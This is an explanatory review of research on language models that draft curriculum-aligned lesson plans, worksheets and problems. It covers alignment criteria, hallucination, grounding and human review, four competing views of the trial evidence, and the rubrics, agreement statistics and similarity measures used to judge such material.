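# Curriculum-Aligned Teaching Material from Large Language Models: The Evidence Across Subjects and Languages

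## What curriculum-aligned material is and how language models produce it

Curriculum-aligned teaching material consists of lesson plans, explanations, exercises and tests that match what an official curriculum expects pupils of a given age to learn. Teachers and textbook publishers have long written it by hand, but since late 2022 many teachers have also drafted it with large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text that write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all run on LLMs and can turn a one-line request into a full lesson plan in seconds. A survey of 2,232 public-school teachers, cited in *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), found that 60% had used AI during the 2024–25 school year and 32% used it at least weekly. Common uses included preparing to teach (37%), making worksheets and activities (33%) and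 adapting material to pupils' needs (28%).

The quality of the drafts is harder to establish than the speed at which models produce them. A correct, well-written lesson can still be wrong for a class if the curriculum places its content in another year or requires more of the pupils.

### Curriculum, standard, syllabus and textbook

A curriculum is the overall plan for what a school system teaches. UNESCO's International Bureau of Education defines it as a description of "what, why, how and how well students should learn" (quoted in ASEM Education's *Curriculum*, 2021). A content standard is an official statement of what pupils of a given age should know or be able to do in a subject. *Civic Education in the Age of AI* (Trust, Maloy and colleagues, 2025) used the Massachusetts eighth-grade civics curriculum, which contains 53 standards under seven topics. One standard covers the Articles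 of Confederation and Shays' Rebellion.

A syllabus lists the topics of a single course, usually in teaching order, and often what the examination will cover. A textbook turns the syllabus into explanations, examples and exercises. Countries use these terms differently, so a study that reports "curriculum alignment" may have compared the material with any of these documents.

Trust and colleagues cite a count in which 39 US states legally require schools to align their curriculum with content standards and 11 more recommend it. Massachusetts teachers have to show administrators that their lesson plans address the state standards. Alignment also matters educationally because, when teachers teach whatever they like, pupils can do well in class, then fail the state test without understanding where they need help, as Martone and Sireci (2009) describe in *Evaluating Alignment Between Curriculum,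 Assessment, and Instruction*. The test results also become hard to interpret. In *What Do We Value?*, an overview from the American research organisation WestEd, Bowzer and Clarke stress that conclusions about what pupils know are accurate only if standards, teaching and tests fit together.

### The parts of alignment

Researchers first studied alignment in tests. Norman Webb, whose method many later studies follow, defined it in 1997 as "the degree to which expectations and assessments are in agreement". Bowzer and Dyke (2023) trace how the idea later widened to include instructional materials and classroom practice. The match between teaching material and a curriculum has five parts: topic, depth, sequence, terminology and assessment.

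Matching a standard's topic is the easiest part of alignment, but it is not enough. In *EDUMATH*, Christ, Molitz and colleagues (2025) had language models write word problems for Virginia's mathematics standards in grades 3 to 5. Their examples include the following standard and two problems written for it, shortened here.

- The grade 4 standard covers multiplication of whole numbers: two digits by one digit, three digits by one digit, or two digits by two digits.
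- A problem that only shares the topic: a school orders 24 boxes of 15 books and arranges them 8 to a display. How many displays can it make?
- A problem that meets the standard: a Pokémon trainer has 14 boxes, and each holds 25 balls. How many balls can she store?

The book problem starts with a suitable multiplication, 24 × 15 = 360, but then requires a division, 360 ÷ 8 = 45, and the standard covers only multiplication. A pupil who gets it wrong may still be able to multiply, so the teacher learns little from the mistake. The other problem requires only one multiplication, 14 × 25 = 350.

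Christ and colleagues distinguish four ways a problem can miss a standard. It can be too hard, omit an important part of the standard, fail to address the standard at all, or require additional topics. Across the nine models they tested, omitted parts accounted for 61% to 100% of the alignment errors, and problems that did not address the standard at all accounted for at most about 11%. A misaligned problem therefore tends to look right at a glance, and a teacher has to compare it with the standard's full wording to find the fault.

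Depth is the level of thinking that a task demands. The California Department of Education's grade 4 fraction standard, *4.NF.2 (Mathematics)*, requires pupils to compare two fractions with different numerators and denominators, record the result with >, = or <, and justify the conclusion. A worksheet that only asks pupils to circle the larger of 3/8 and 5/12 covers the topic but omits the justification. Human test writers produced similarly shallow material before language models did. In a 1999 study reviewed by Martone and Sireci, Webb compared mathematics tests with standards in four states and found that the test items generally demanded a lower level of knowledge than the standards and covered too little of their range.

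Sequence matters because pupils can use only what they have already learned. Virginia's mathematics standards build on one another, so an exercise that requires a method from next year is unsuitable for this year's class. Terminology covers the words, symbols and methods that a particular school system uses. *Automated Generation of Curriculum-Aligned Multiple-Choice Questions for Malaysian Secondary Mathematics* (2025) gives examples from the first year of Malaysian secondary school, where pupils learn the term *tertib menaik* (ascending order) and add integers on a number line. A worksheet that uses another method could confuse them even if its mathematics is correct. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (2026), a study of Nepal's school curriculum, extends the point to settings and examples: Atlantic hurricanes are a poor introduction to a lesson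 on the monsoon, and dollars are a poor choice for teaching arithmetic to children who use rupees.

Alignment with assessment means that classroom tasks match the tasks pupils will be assessed on. If the examination requires a written justification, a term of multiple-choice practice leaves pupils unprepared, even if it covers the same topics.

### How a language model writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. During the main stage of training, developers run the model over a very large collection of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. They then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software adds one of the more likely ones to the text and repeats the process.

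This process produces fluent lesson plans because the training text contains a great many of them, and they follow a familiar shape, with objectives, a warm-up, a main activity and a closing question. But the basic cycle has no step that checks a sentence against the facts or a syllabus. Current products can add such steps, for instance by searching the web or working through a calculation before they answer.

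Researchers call a fluent statement that is false or has no support in its sources a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that ordinary training leads to some such errors even when the training text contains none. Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Poor sorting then implies poor writing, through the inequality

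error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text at that threshold. Both corrections are small in the cases that matter most. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, and δ tends to be small after the main stage of training.

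A model can sort true statements from false ones well only when the facts follow a pattern. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays after pretraining. Later training could in principle teach it to answer "I don't know". However, most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so developers who train for high scores reward guessing. DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it had the answer, and it gave three different wrong dates.

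School curricula contain both widely repeated facts and rare ones. The rules for adding fractions appear in many texts, while the week in which one country's scheme of work introduces them may appear in only one document. Kalai and colleagues did not test curricula, but their result gives reason to expect models to be more reliable on subject content than on the details of a particular syllabus. The Malaysian study offers a similar expectation, on the grounds that the training text is mostly English and contains little about Malaysian schooling.

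Material can also be accurate but off the curriculum. In *MathFish*, Lucy and August (2024) assembled 385 descriptions of school mathematics skills, or standards, and about 9,900 problems labelled with them, then had models decide which standards each problem addressed. The models tended to choose standards that were close to the right one but subtly different. This early test covered recognising standards, not writing for them, but it does show how near misses arise, since neighbouring standards share most of their vocabulary. *Classroom AI* (2026) starts from a related observation, that models struggle to give grade-appropriate answers.

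### Ways to steer the output

The simplest approach is a plain prompt, a short request with no supporting material. Trust and colleagues asked ten history teachers how they would request a lesson plan. Most wrote broad prompts, so the researchers used the form "Write a lesson plan for" followed by the name of a standard. When a prompt omits details such as the length of the lesson or what the class did last week, the model fills them in with whatever is typical.

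A structured prompt gives the model more detail, such as the full wording of the standard, limits on difficulty, worked examples, or a division of the job into steps. *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons* (2025) reports that lessons from GPT-4o scored higher when the system split the writing into sub-tasks than when it wrote each lesson in one step. The lessons were for training mathematics tutors, and only two people evaluated them, so the finding is tentative.

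Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) looks up passages in a source collection, such as the official textbook, and gives them to the model before it writes. It is one form of grounding, which means basing the output on supplied sources.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on chosen examples. Christ and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, on word problems that teachers had checked, and added a filter to discard weak output. The share of problems that were solvable, accurate, appropriate and aligned rose from 64% to 86%. On a larger model, Qwen 3 30B, the filter raised the share from 87% to 95% without fine-tuning.

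In human review, the teacher who will use the material or a curator reviews the model's draft. A curator is a subject teacher who checks and corrects generated material before other teachers receive it. *GenAITEd Ghana* (2026) cites the lesson-planning system Shiksha Copilot as a large-scale example of curation. Many systems combine several of these methods, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributes.

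### What researchers study, and the measures they use

*SciEval* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) names lesson plans, assessment questions and classroom activities as typical of what educators now generate. Other studies examine explanations, worksheets, slides and word problems. *PustakAI* (2025) tests answers to questions on India's national syllabus in English and science for grades 6 to 8, and *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of risks, also covers stories and images. Results for one kind of material may not hold for another. A reviewer can check the answer to a multiple-choice question in a minute, but the faults of a lesson plan may appear only when a class tries to follow it.

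Many studies use Bloom's taxonomy to describe the thinking that a task demands. Benjamin Bloom and colleagues published it in 1956, and a revision followed in 2001. Its six levels are easiest to see when applied to a single topic, here Shays' Rebellion, an uprising of Massachusetts farmers in 1786 and 1787.

| Level | A task at this level |
|---|---|
| Remember | Name the year in which the rebellion began |
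| Understand | Explain why the farmers rebelled |
| Apply | Use the idea of a weak central government to interpret an unfamiliar case |
| Analyse | Compare how two letters from the time describe the rebels |
| Evaluate | Argue whether the state's response was justified |
| Create | Draft a change to the Articles of Confederation that would have met the farmers' complaints |

Trust and colleagues count the first three levels as lower-order thinking and the last three as higher-order. An activity's level depends on what pupils have to do, so one headed "Analyse" is still lower-order if they only have to copy a list of causes.

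Reviewers can judge a lesson plan on paper, but that doesn't show whether it helps anyone. A randomised controlled trial tests this by randomly assigning people or schools to two groups, one that uses the AI tool and one that carries on as before. With enough participants, random assignment spreads keen teachers and strong pupils roughly evenly between the groups, so researchers can attribute a later difference in results to the tool. If teachers chose for themselves, the keenest might pick the tool, and their pupils might have done better anyway.

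Trials often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Researchers divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the SD, which puts results from different tests on a common scale. On a test with an SD of 15 points, a gain of 3 points is an effect of 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the group (the 50th percentile) to about the 58th percentile, and an effect of 0.5 SD moves the same pupil to about the 69th.

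### Results from older models

Most studies tested models at least a generation behind those of late 2026. Trust and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024. Li and colleagues, publishing in April 2026, tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models are older because research takes time, and some are small because small models are cheaper to study.

An error rate from such a study describes one model, with one kind of prompt, at one time. Models have since improved greatly at mathematics and factual questions, so an old figure for wrong answers probably overstates the current problem. That improvement doesn't necessarily reduce faults that come from missing information. A stronger model may be better at finding the official syllabus, but a one-line prompt still gives it no information about what the class covered last week. Comparisons within a study, such as the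 same model with and without a textbook, are likely to stay accurate for longer than the scores themselves, but the gap can narrow as the unaided model improves.

A newer version does not guarantee closer alignment either. In the tests by Christ and colleagues, 92.8% of GPT-4o's problems met all four criteria. OpenAI's later models GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 scored 92.0% and 92.8%, and the 0.8-point difference is well within sampling error. The scores may have been near a ceiling, or the language model that did the scoring may have missed finer distinctions, since it agreed with human reviewers only about 75% of the time.

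*AI in K-12 Instructional Materials*, a September 2026 article from EdReports, an American organisation that reviews school materials, warns that research on an established commercial product may not apply to AI features that the publisher adds later. A buyer therefore needs to find out which version the researchers tested and whether it included the AI features.

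## Four views of what the evidence shows

Researchers, funders and tool builders disagree about whether generated drafts are good enough to use, what would improve them, and how much of the work teachers should hand over. Most of the disagreement is among four positions. Each began with a particular study or tool, so its holders know one kind of evidence better than the rest.

### Usable now, with no measured loss of quality

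The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials of teaching methods, takes the most favourable view. It has paid for two randomised trials of lesson planning with AI, one of ChatGPT and one of Aila, a lesson assistant from Oak National Academy, which provides free teaching resources with UK government backing.

One view is that schools have a reason to use these tools because they reduce a real burden without a visible loss of quality. Almost all the teachers in the Aila trial described lesson planning as stressful and thought they spent too much time on it, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*. The tools cut preparation time by about a quarter in one trial and just under a third in the other, and reviewers judged the resources no worse than those of the comparison group.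 The Foundation suggests using the tools for routine tasks such as adapting materials, generating resources or planning unfamiliar content.

"No worse" means no worse than what teachers would otherwise have used, which may be the right comparison for a school deciding what to do next term. *Bots and Beginners* (2025) offers some support from another setting. Ten teacher educators rated AI-generated social studies plans above those of trainee teachers without knowing who had written each one, though they saw only six plans in all. The Foundation's conclusion also concerns teachers working with a tool, and many of them adapted Aila's output before they taught from it, so the conclusion doesn't extend to unedited drafts.

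The Foundation heavily qualifies its own case. Its chief executive, Becky Francis, says AI is far from a "silver bullet" for workload, and that providing a tool does not lead to sustained use. Teachers in the Aila trial used it for only about 7% of their lessons. The Foundation adds that saving time does not necessarily improve teaching, and that teachers still have to check whether material is accurate, well sequenced and suitable for their pupils. It also raises the possibility that a tool that takes over planning completely could affect teachers' expertise. The Foundation treats the effect of generative AI on learning as an open question, which a £2.5 million research fund will examine, including the effect of that kind of offloading.

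### Complete in appearance, undemanding in content

Torrey Trust, Robert Maloy and their colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst judge a lesson by what pupils would do in it. Their case appears in the civics study and, in plainer words, in Trust and Maloy's *AI-generated lesson plans fall short on inspiring students and promoting critical thinking*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. General-purpose chatbots learned from text drawn largely from the internet, and their developers did not originally build them for teachers.
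2. Their lessons therefore tend to be typical ones, which follow the "recite and recall" pattern of traditional schooling.
3. The plan arrives with objectives, activities, an assessment and homework. It looks finished, so a teacher who is short of time may use it as it stands.
4. Pupils need practice in weighing evidence, forming opinions and acting on them if they are to take part in a democracy. Recitation gives them little of this.

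In Klein's *Why AI May Not Be Ready to Write Your Lesson Plans* (2025), Maloy describes AI-generated lesson plans as "a conventional textbook represented in a different way". Trust and colleagues found that about nine in ten activities in the plans they studied were at the three lower levels of Bloom's taxonomy, so they urge teachers to "remix, revise, and reenergize" the plans.

Trust and Maloy also advise teachers to form a plan first, and then ask the chatbot for, for example, ten ways to teach Shays' Rebellion or fifteen ways to improve the plan. For teachers who want a full draft, they recommend a detailed prompt, such as one asking for at least three activities at the "evaluate" or "create" level. They found some stimulating ideas in the chatbot-written plans, especially among the homework suggestions, and they don't want teachers to give up the tools.

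The third premise is the least secure. Trust and colleagues expected busy teachers to take the first draft, partly because only two of the ten they asked would have written a follow-up request. They leave open whether teachers follow such plans step by step or rework them. They also cite research that found similar weaknesses in the lesson plans teachers sell one another online. Shallow lessons therefore predate AI, and the Education Endowment Foundation could also be right, because if the usual material is undemanding, a generated lesson can be undemanding too without being any worse.

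### Dependable when tied to the curriculum and reviewed by people

People who build tools for a particular school system accept much of this criticism but draw a different conclusion. The best-documented case is Shiksha Copilot, a lesson-planning assistant for government schools in the Indian state of Karnataka. Its builders, Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues (2025), grant in *Shiksha Copilot* that language models write fluently but often fall short on factual accuracy, cultural sensitivity and fit with local conditions, especially outside the West.

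The system bases each draft on the official textbook because the textbook supplies much of the missing context. Curators then correct the draft, and the class teacher adapts it. This division of labour makes sense because a curator's correction reaches every teacher who receives the plan, while only the class teacher knows the pupils. On this view, nobody has to rely on the model alone. Dennison and colleagues want the model to have a limited part in drafting and refining, with teachers accountable for the decisions.

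In Karnataka, a lesson plan has to follow an official format as well as the syllabus. School administrators require written plans as evidence of preparation, and the education department prescribes five phases: engage, explore, explain, elaborate and evaluate. A general chatbot's plan could therefore be teachable but not acceptable to administrators. Before the tool was built, the team's partner organisation held discussions with 29 teachers, who asked for plans that met both requirements.

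Oak takes a related approach with Aila. A teacher selects a year group, subject and topic. Aila then suggests a learning objective based on England's National Curriculum, along with activities, and the teacher refines the plan. John Roberts, Oak's interim chief executive, makes a fairly modest claim for Aila in Hills and Henkel's *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?* (2026), stressing that it saves time for teachers planning a lesson from scratch, particularly those new to the profession. Researchers at the Australian organisation Learning First, quoted by publicanpolicy in *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, go further and say AI adds value only if education experts have helped to design the tool and someone has tested it rigorously.

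Builders differ on how much freedom to give the model. iCivics, an American provider of civics lessons, limits its assistant to finding lessons it has already vetted. This avoids newly invented content, but teachers can't get lessons written to order. Burgess (2026), in *Teachers-in-the-Lead*, thinks review comes too late to give teachers a proper say, and she wants them to help design the tools. She takes up the objection that the phrase "human in the loop" makes AI the main actor and the teacher a safeguard. One of her cases is Lesson Genie, a WhatsApp chatbot in Pakistan. Teachers with several grades in one room give it a topic or a page range from the approved textbook, and it plans for all the grades together.

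The builders' main qualification is that Shiksha Copilot's English plans were reliable but the Kannada versions needed extensive edits, so people had to do the most work in the language the model handled worst. Review also costs money. Philanthropic grants paid for the curators, the deployment and the use of the model, and a school system without such funding might be tempted to keep the software and drop the curators.

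### Sound documents, weaker teaching

The three positions so far concern the material or the time it takes to prepare. The educational psychologist Paul Kirschner thinks this misses what preparation is for. His *Efficient ≠ Good* argues that a lesson plan or worksheet becomes useful only when a knowledgeable teacher selects examples, anticipates misconceptions, puts explanations in order and judges what the pupils already know. Teachers do much of this thinking while they prepare. A teacher who takes a finished lesson from a model can skip it, and then enters the classroom with a weaker grasp of the content and of pupils' likely difficulties, so the teaching suffers even if a reviewer would find no fault with the document.

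Kirschner builds on *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a randomised trial in Turkish schools that Sungu, Lira and Duckworth released in June 2026. Pupils whose teachers received an AI tool reported lower motivation. Exam results did not change on average, but they fell among pupils of lower-performing teachers. The researchers see a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another but has different interests. A teacher who delegates preparation saves time, while the pupils bear any loss in lesson quality.

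In Barshay's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (2026), Alp Sungu suggests that motivation also dropped because teachers who use generated material lose their "personal voice" and uniform lessons are a bit more boring. This is a conjecture, as is the claim that teachers stopped thinking the lessons through, because the researchers neither observed classrooms nor analysed the generated materials. Teachers typically sent the tool only two prompts per conversation, which looks like delegation, but publicanpolicy points out that they may have reworked the output elsewhere.

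Kirschner also applies his premise beyond AI, to teachers' editions of textbooks and to lessons in which a colleague has done the groundwork. If it holds without exception, almost any ready-made lesson is a risk. Burgess cites strong evidence to the contrary. In low- and middle-income countries, programmes that combine structured lesson plans with learning materials and continuing support for teachers improve learning cost-effectively. The support may be essential to that result. If so, ready-made plans help teachers who learn how to use them, and Kirschner's warning applies mainly to teachers who get only the plan.

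Neither Kirschner nor Sungu wants to ban the tools. Kirschner accepts them for low-stakes administration, finding resources and commenting on a teacher's proposals. He also notes that the trial lasted one semester and tested one tool. In FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, a reprint of Barshay's column, Sungu rejects the conclusion that AI "will ruin education" and calls for teacher training, guardrails and better interfaces. He uses AI to make games and polls for his university classes, but finds that correcting them takes as much time as he saves.

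### The scarcity of independent information

These arguments rest on a small number of studies. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a 2026 Stanford review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, identified only 20 papers with strong evidence of cause and effect, and very few of them concerned teachers in American schools. A school choosing a commercial product usually has even less evidence to guide its choice.

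EdReports examined what ten American providers (four large publishers, three mid-sized ones and three companies that began with digital products) tell the public about their AI products. All ten promised in some form that AI supports teachers without replacing them, but it was unclear whether all of them had built in human review. Nearly all advertised that teachers trust or love their products, usually without saying how they had measured this. Only one cited third-party evidence on pupils' results with the AI tool itself. Two named an independent evaluator for their AI feature, and one of those evaluations covered bias and transparency, not learning. Some companies displayed results for an older programme on the page that advertised its new AI version.

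The providers also said little about how generated material fits the surrounding curriculum. This matters most for the builders' position, because "aligned" and "human in the loop" can describe either Shiksha Copilot's process or a vague marketing promise. A buyer has to ask which documents the model receives, who reviews the output, and whether that review happens before pupils see it. Tools that generate exercises directly for pupils may give teachers no chance to intervene.

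Independent reviewers have so far focused on risk. Common Sense Media had rated the learning potential of more than 2,800 educational products, but paused those reviews in January 2026 to assess the dangers of AI products for children. EdReports found no standard way to compare the instructional quality of AI features. For its own brief, it relied on public information from a small selection of companies and tested no products, and it drew no conclusion about whether AI improves or harms learning.

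### Where the views meet and where they part

Nobody in this debate recommends teaching from an unchecked draft. The four views are mostly compatible in other respects too, because the studies measured different things. Generated resources could match the standard of ordinary ones, be too undemanding for pupils, improve when the model is given the textbook, and still do harm when a teacher stops preparing.

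Two conflicts are harder to resolve. First, the Turkish tool already drew on a database of official curriculum materials, according to publicanpolicy, so grounding alone did not prevent the drop in motivation. However, teachers prompted it directly, without the curators who correct Shiksha Copilot's plans. Second, the evidence conflicts over who should use these tools. The Education Endowment Foundation reports the greatest benefits for teachers who are new or less confident in their subject, while Sungu and colleagues found the academic harm among pupils of lower-performing teachers. The two groups may be different teachers, and the first finding concerns time saved while the second concerns exam results. But if the groups overlap, the teachers who save the most time may also be those whose pupils' results suffer most.

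The disagreement turns on eight questions:

1. **How should reviewers measure alignment and quality?** Someone who compares a lesson with ordinary material and someone who counts its demanding activities can reach opposite verdicts on the same plan.
2. **Does giving the model the curriculum keep its output on the curriculum?** The builders' case depends on it.
3. **How accurate is the material across school subjects?** The more errors a draft contains, and the harder they are to spot, the less a quick review is worth.
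4. **Are the lessons well designed for learning?** Trust and Maloy blame the typical output of general chatbots, which leaves open how far better prompts or purpose-built tools can improve it.
5. **Does quality hold in languages other than English?** If it doesn't, human review has to make up the difference.
6. **Do teachers save time without losing quality?** The Foundation's answer is yes, but substantial revision of the kind Trust and Maloy want could use up the saving.
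7. **How do teachers choose, check and adapt the material?** The builders count on teachers to adapt it, while Kirschner fears that many will simply copy it.
8. **What happens to pupils' motivation and learning?** A loss here could outweigh the time saved, however good the documents are.

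## How alignment and lesson quality are measured

A reviewer can score a generated lesson against written criteria, compare it with another lesson without knowing who wrote either, apply a formula to its text, have a second language model assess it, or test a learner afterwards. Each method detects some faults and misses others, so a figure such as "96% aligned" can depend more on who scored the material than on the material itself.

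### Expert scoring with a rubric

A rubric is a written set of criteria that reviewers use to score material. The usual rubric for American science lessons is EQuIP (Educators Evaluating the Quality of Instructional Products), which measures fit with the Next Generation Science Standards (NGSS). More than 40 states have adopted or adapted these standards. EQuIP dates from 2014, and thousands of educators and developers have used it, according to WestEd (2021).

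The standards expect pupils to combine three "dimensions": the practices of scientists and engineers, such as analysing data; core ideas, such as energy; and concepts that cut across the sciences, such as cause and effect. NextGenScience's *EQuIP Rubric for Lessons & Units* (2016) groups its criteria into three categories:

- **Design:** pupils use the three dimensions together to explain a phenomenon or solve a problem.
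- **Instructional supports:** the lesson is accurate and relevant, builds on earlier learning, draws out pupils' ideas and helps those who struggle.
- **Monitoring progress:** the tasks produce visible evidence of learning, and teachers get guidance on scoring it.

Twelve criteria apply to a single lesson and seven more to a unit. For each one, reviewers note where the lesson meets it and why that passage counts as evidence. They then give each category 0 to 3 points, and a total of 8 or 9 marks an example of high quality. If the design category scores below 2, a review for official approval stops there, so good teacher notes can't make up for weak alignment. NextGenScience advises reviewers to train for at least two days, score alone, and then discuss the results as a team.

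A rubric score rates only the written lesson. Even a top-rated lesson needs adjusting for a particular class, and the score doesn't measure how well a teacher will do that. EQuIP is also based on a particular view of good science teaching. A lesson made up of a clear explanation and practice questions would probably score poorly because pupils don't investigate anything, although some teachers would defend it.

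Trained experts can read the same criterion in opposite ways. *Judging the Judges* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a grade 3 lesson in which pupils build sculptures that balance on a point. One expert scored the lesson 3 because pupils predict, test and revise their designs. The other scored it 1 because nothing prompts pupils to use ideas such as force, so the activity could pass for arts and crafts.

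### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers check a rubric by having two people score the same material. The share of identical scores is easy to understand but can mislead, since two careless reviewers who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures how much two reviewers agree beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two reviewers each pass 90 of 100 lessons and agree on 84. If they had passed lessons at random at that rate, they would both have passed 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both rejected 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would have agreed on 82% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. If each had passed only 50 lessons, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% agreement would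 give a kappa of 0.68. For scores on a scale, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a gap of two points four times as heavily as a gap of one.

The coders who built SciEval, the April 2026 collection of scored science lessons, began with 60.6% agreement on 29 lessons, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.227. After two meetings to settle decision rules, Li and colleagues had them score the same lessons again, and agreement rose to 89.7%, with a kappa of 0.724. Some of that gain must come from having discussed those lessons. A later check on 24 lessons is better evidence that the rules worked, with 95% agreement and a kappa of 0.858. However, the coders had an easier job than reviewers who start from nothing, because they took scores and reasons from official EQuIP reports on whole units and traced them to individual lessons.

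### Blind comparison

In a blind comparison, reviewers see two or more lessons without knowing which came from a model, so their opinion of AI can't affect their judgement. The teacher educators in *Bots and Beginners* compared lessons this way, as did the teacher panels in the English trials of ChatGPT and Aila.

A blind comparison gives a relative result, so a generated lesson can beat a trainee's plan and still miss the standard. Reviewers also favour visible features such as tidy formatting unless they have criteria that direct them to other qualities. Blind panels therefore work best with a rubric and with comparison material that a school would have used.

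### Text similarity and readability formulas

Software can compare a lesson with a syllabus in a fraction of a second. It first turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and then calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

In the simplest version each number counts how often a word occurs. A score of 1 means that the texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 means that they share none. Take a grade 1 standard, shortened to "Add three whole numbers with a sum up to 20", and two exercises:

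- "Add the three numbers to find the sum of the beads: 4, 5 and 6."
- "Add the three numbers to find the sum of the beads: 11, 12 and 6."

Without small words such as "the", the standard has six terms and each exercise has nine, counting numerals. Each exercise shares four terms with the standard: "add", "three", "numbers" and "sum". Both therefore score 4 / (√6 × √9) = 0.54. But the first sum is 15 and the second is 29, so only the first exercise meets the standard. In the MathFish study, a teacher rejected a generated bead problem for the same mistake, because 11 + 12 already exceeds 20, although GPT-4 had judged the problem fully aligned.

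Current systems mostly use embeddings, vectors that a neural network produces so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Embeddings capture the link between "total" and "sum", but they still measure overall resemblance, and a limit on the size of a number contributes little to that. The Malaysian question-generation study used embeddings to compare its questions with official curriculum documents. *Scaling Item-to-Standard Alignment with Large Language Models* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Razavi and Powers, 2025) tested similarity alone by using it to rank the possible skills for 3,011 mathematics and reading questions from kindergarten to grade 5. Depending on the grade and subject, the right skill came first for between 9% and 55% of questions, and among the first five for between 50% and 85%. Similarity is therefore reasonable for drawing up a shortlist of skills, but too unreliable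 to certify alignment.

SciEval has a related weakness, because its evidence measure can't detect wrong page citations. Li and colleagues count a model's evidence as correct if its cosine similarity to the experts' evidence reaches 0.65. For a lesson on hail, two models gave the right score and quoted relevant passages about weather-balloon data, but both cited the wrong pages, so a teacher would have to search the document for the passages.

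Readability formulas ignore the syllabus altogether. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade needed to read an English text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid formula puts the sentence "A set is open if each point in it has a ball that fits in it" at about grade 3, because it has 16 words and 17 syllables, even though it is a definition from university mathematics. A teacher can use the formula to spot long sentences and long words, but it doesn't measure how hard the ideas are, whether the statement is true or whether pupils have met the topic.

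### Matching a problem to its standard

Experts usually match test questions to standards by hand, one question at a time, as *Text-Based Approaches to Item Alignment to Content Standards* (2025) describes. Curriculum reviewers told Lucy and August that reviewing a full set of published materials can take six to eight months. A model that could do the matching would help publishers and could also check generated material.

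In the 2024 MathFish study, models checked whether a problem met a single standard, and they were less accurate when the wrong standards were more similar to the right one. In one problem, pupils predict the weight of ten marshmallows when one weighs 7.2 grams. The problem practises place value but does not meet the grade 4 place-value standard, which covers only whole numbers.

Finding every matching standard proved much harder. GPT-4 identified the exact set for 4.8% of problems and at least one correct standard for 50.2%. It tended to attach too many standards, about three per problem compared with the publishers' 1.7. People can also attach too many. When Christ and colleagues had an education student label about a thousand word problems, a colleague with teaching experience often had to remove some of the labels.

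Lucy and August then had three models write 100 problems each for given standards. Sixteen teachers who review curricula judged the problems, and so did GPT-4.

| Model that wrote the problems | Fully aligned, according to teachers | Fully or partly aligned, according to teachers | Fully aligned, according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 85% | 96% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 35% | 80% | 84% |
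| Llama 2 70B | 19% | 64% | 76% |

GPT-4 ranked the three models in the same order as the teachers did, so a lenient judge can still help users choose between models. However, GPT-4's percentages were far too high to use as estimates of alignment.

Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues followed up with newer models and added reading as a subject. They paired each question with its correct skill and with three wrong ones: a skill from another subject, one from another area of the same subject, and a closely related one. GPT-4o-mini classified between 77% and 93% of the pairs correctly, depending on grade and subject. Three quarters of the pairs were mismatched, so a program that always answered "misaligned" would have scored 75%. Kappa, calculated from the published error rates, is about 0.5 for grade 3 reading, the weakest result, and about 0.8 for grade 4 mathematics, the strongest.

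The model had the most trouble with mismatches between closely related parts of the curriculum. In the worst grades it caught only 45% of these in mathematics and 49% in reading. A stricter prompt raised the figures to 54% and 71%, but the model then rejected more questions that were correctly matched. A publisher has to decide whether it is worse to send good questions to a human reviewer or to let mismatched ones reach pupils.

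GPT-4o-mini chose the right skill from the full list for the grade for 58% to 81% of mathematics questions, but for only 39% of grade 3 reading questions. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues then used text similarity to cut the list to 15 candidates and gave it to the larger GPT-4o, which chose correctly for 49% of questions in grade 3 reading and 92% in kindergarten mathematics. Reading skills overlap more than mathematics skills. For example, one question required pupils to work out the meaning of "tragic" from a passage. The intended skill was using context clues, but the model chose a general skill about learning vocabulary.

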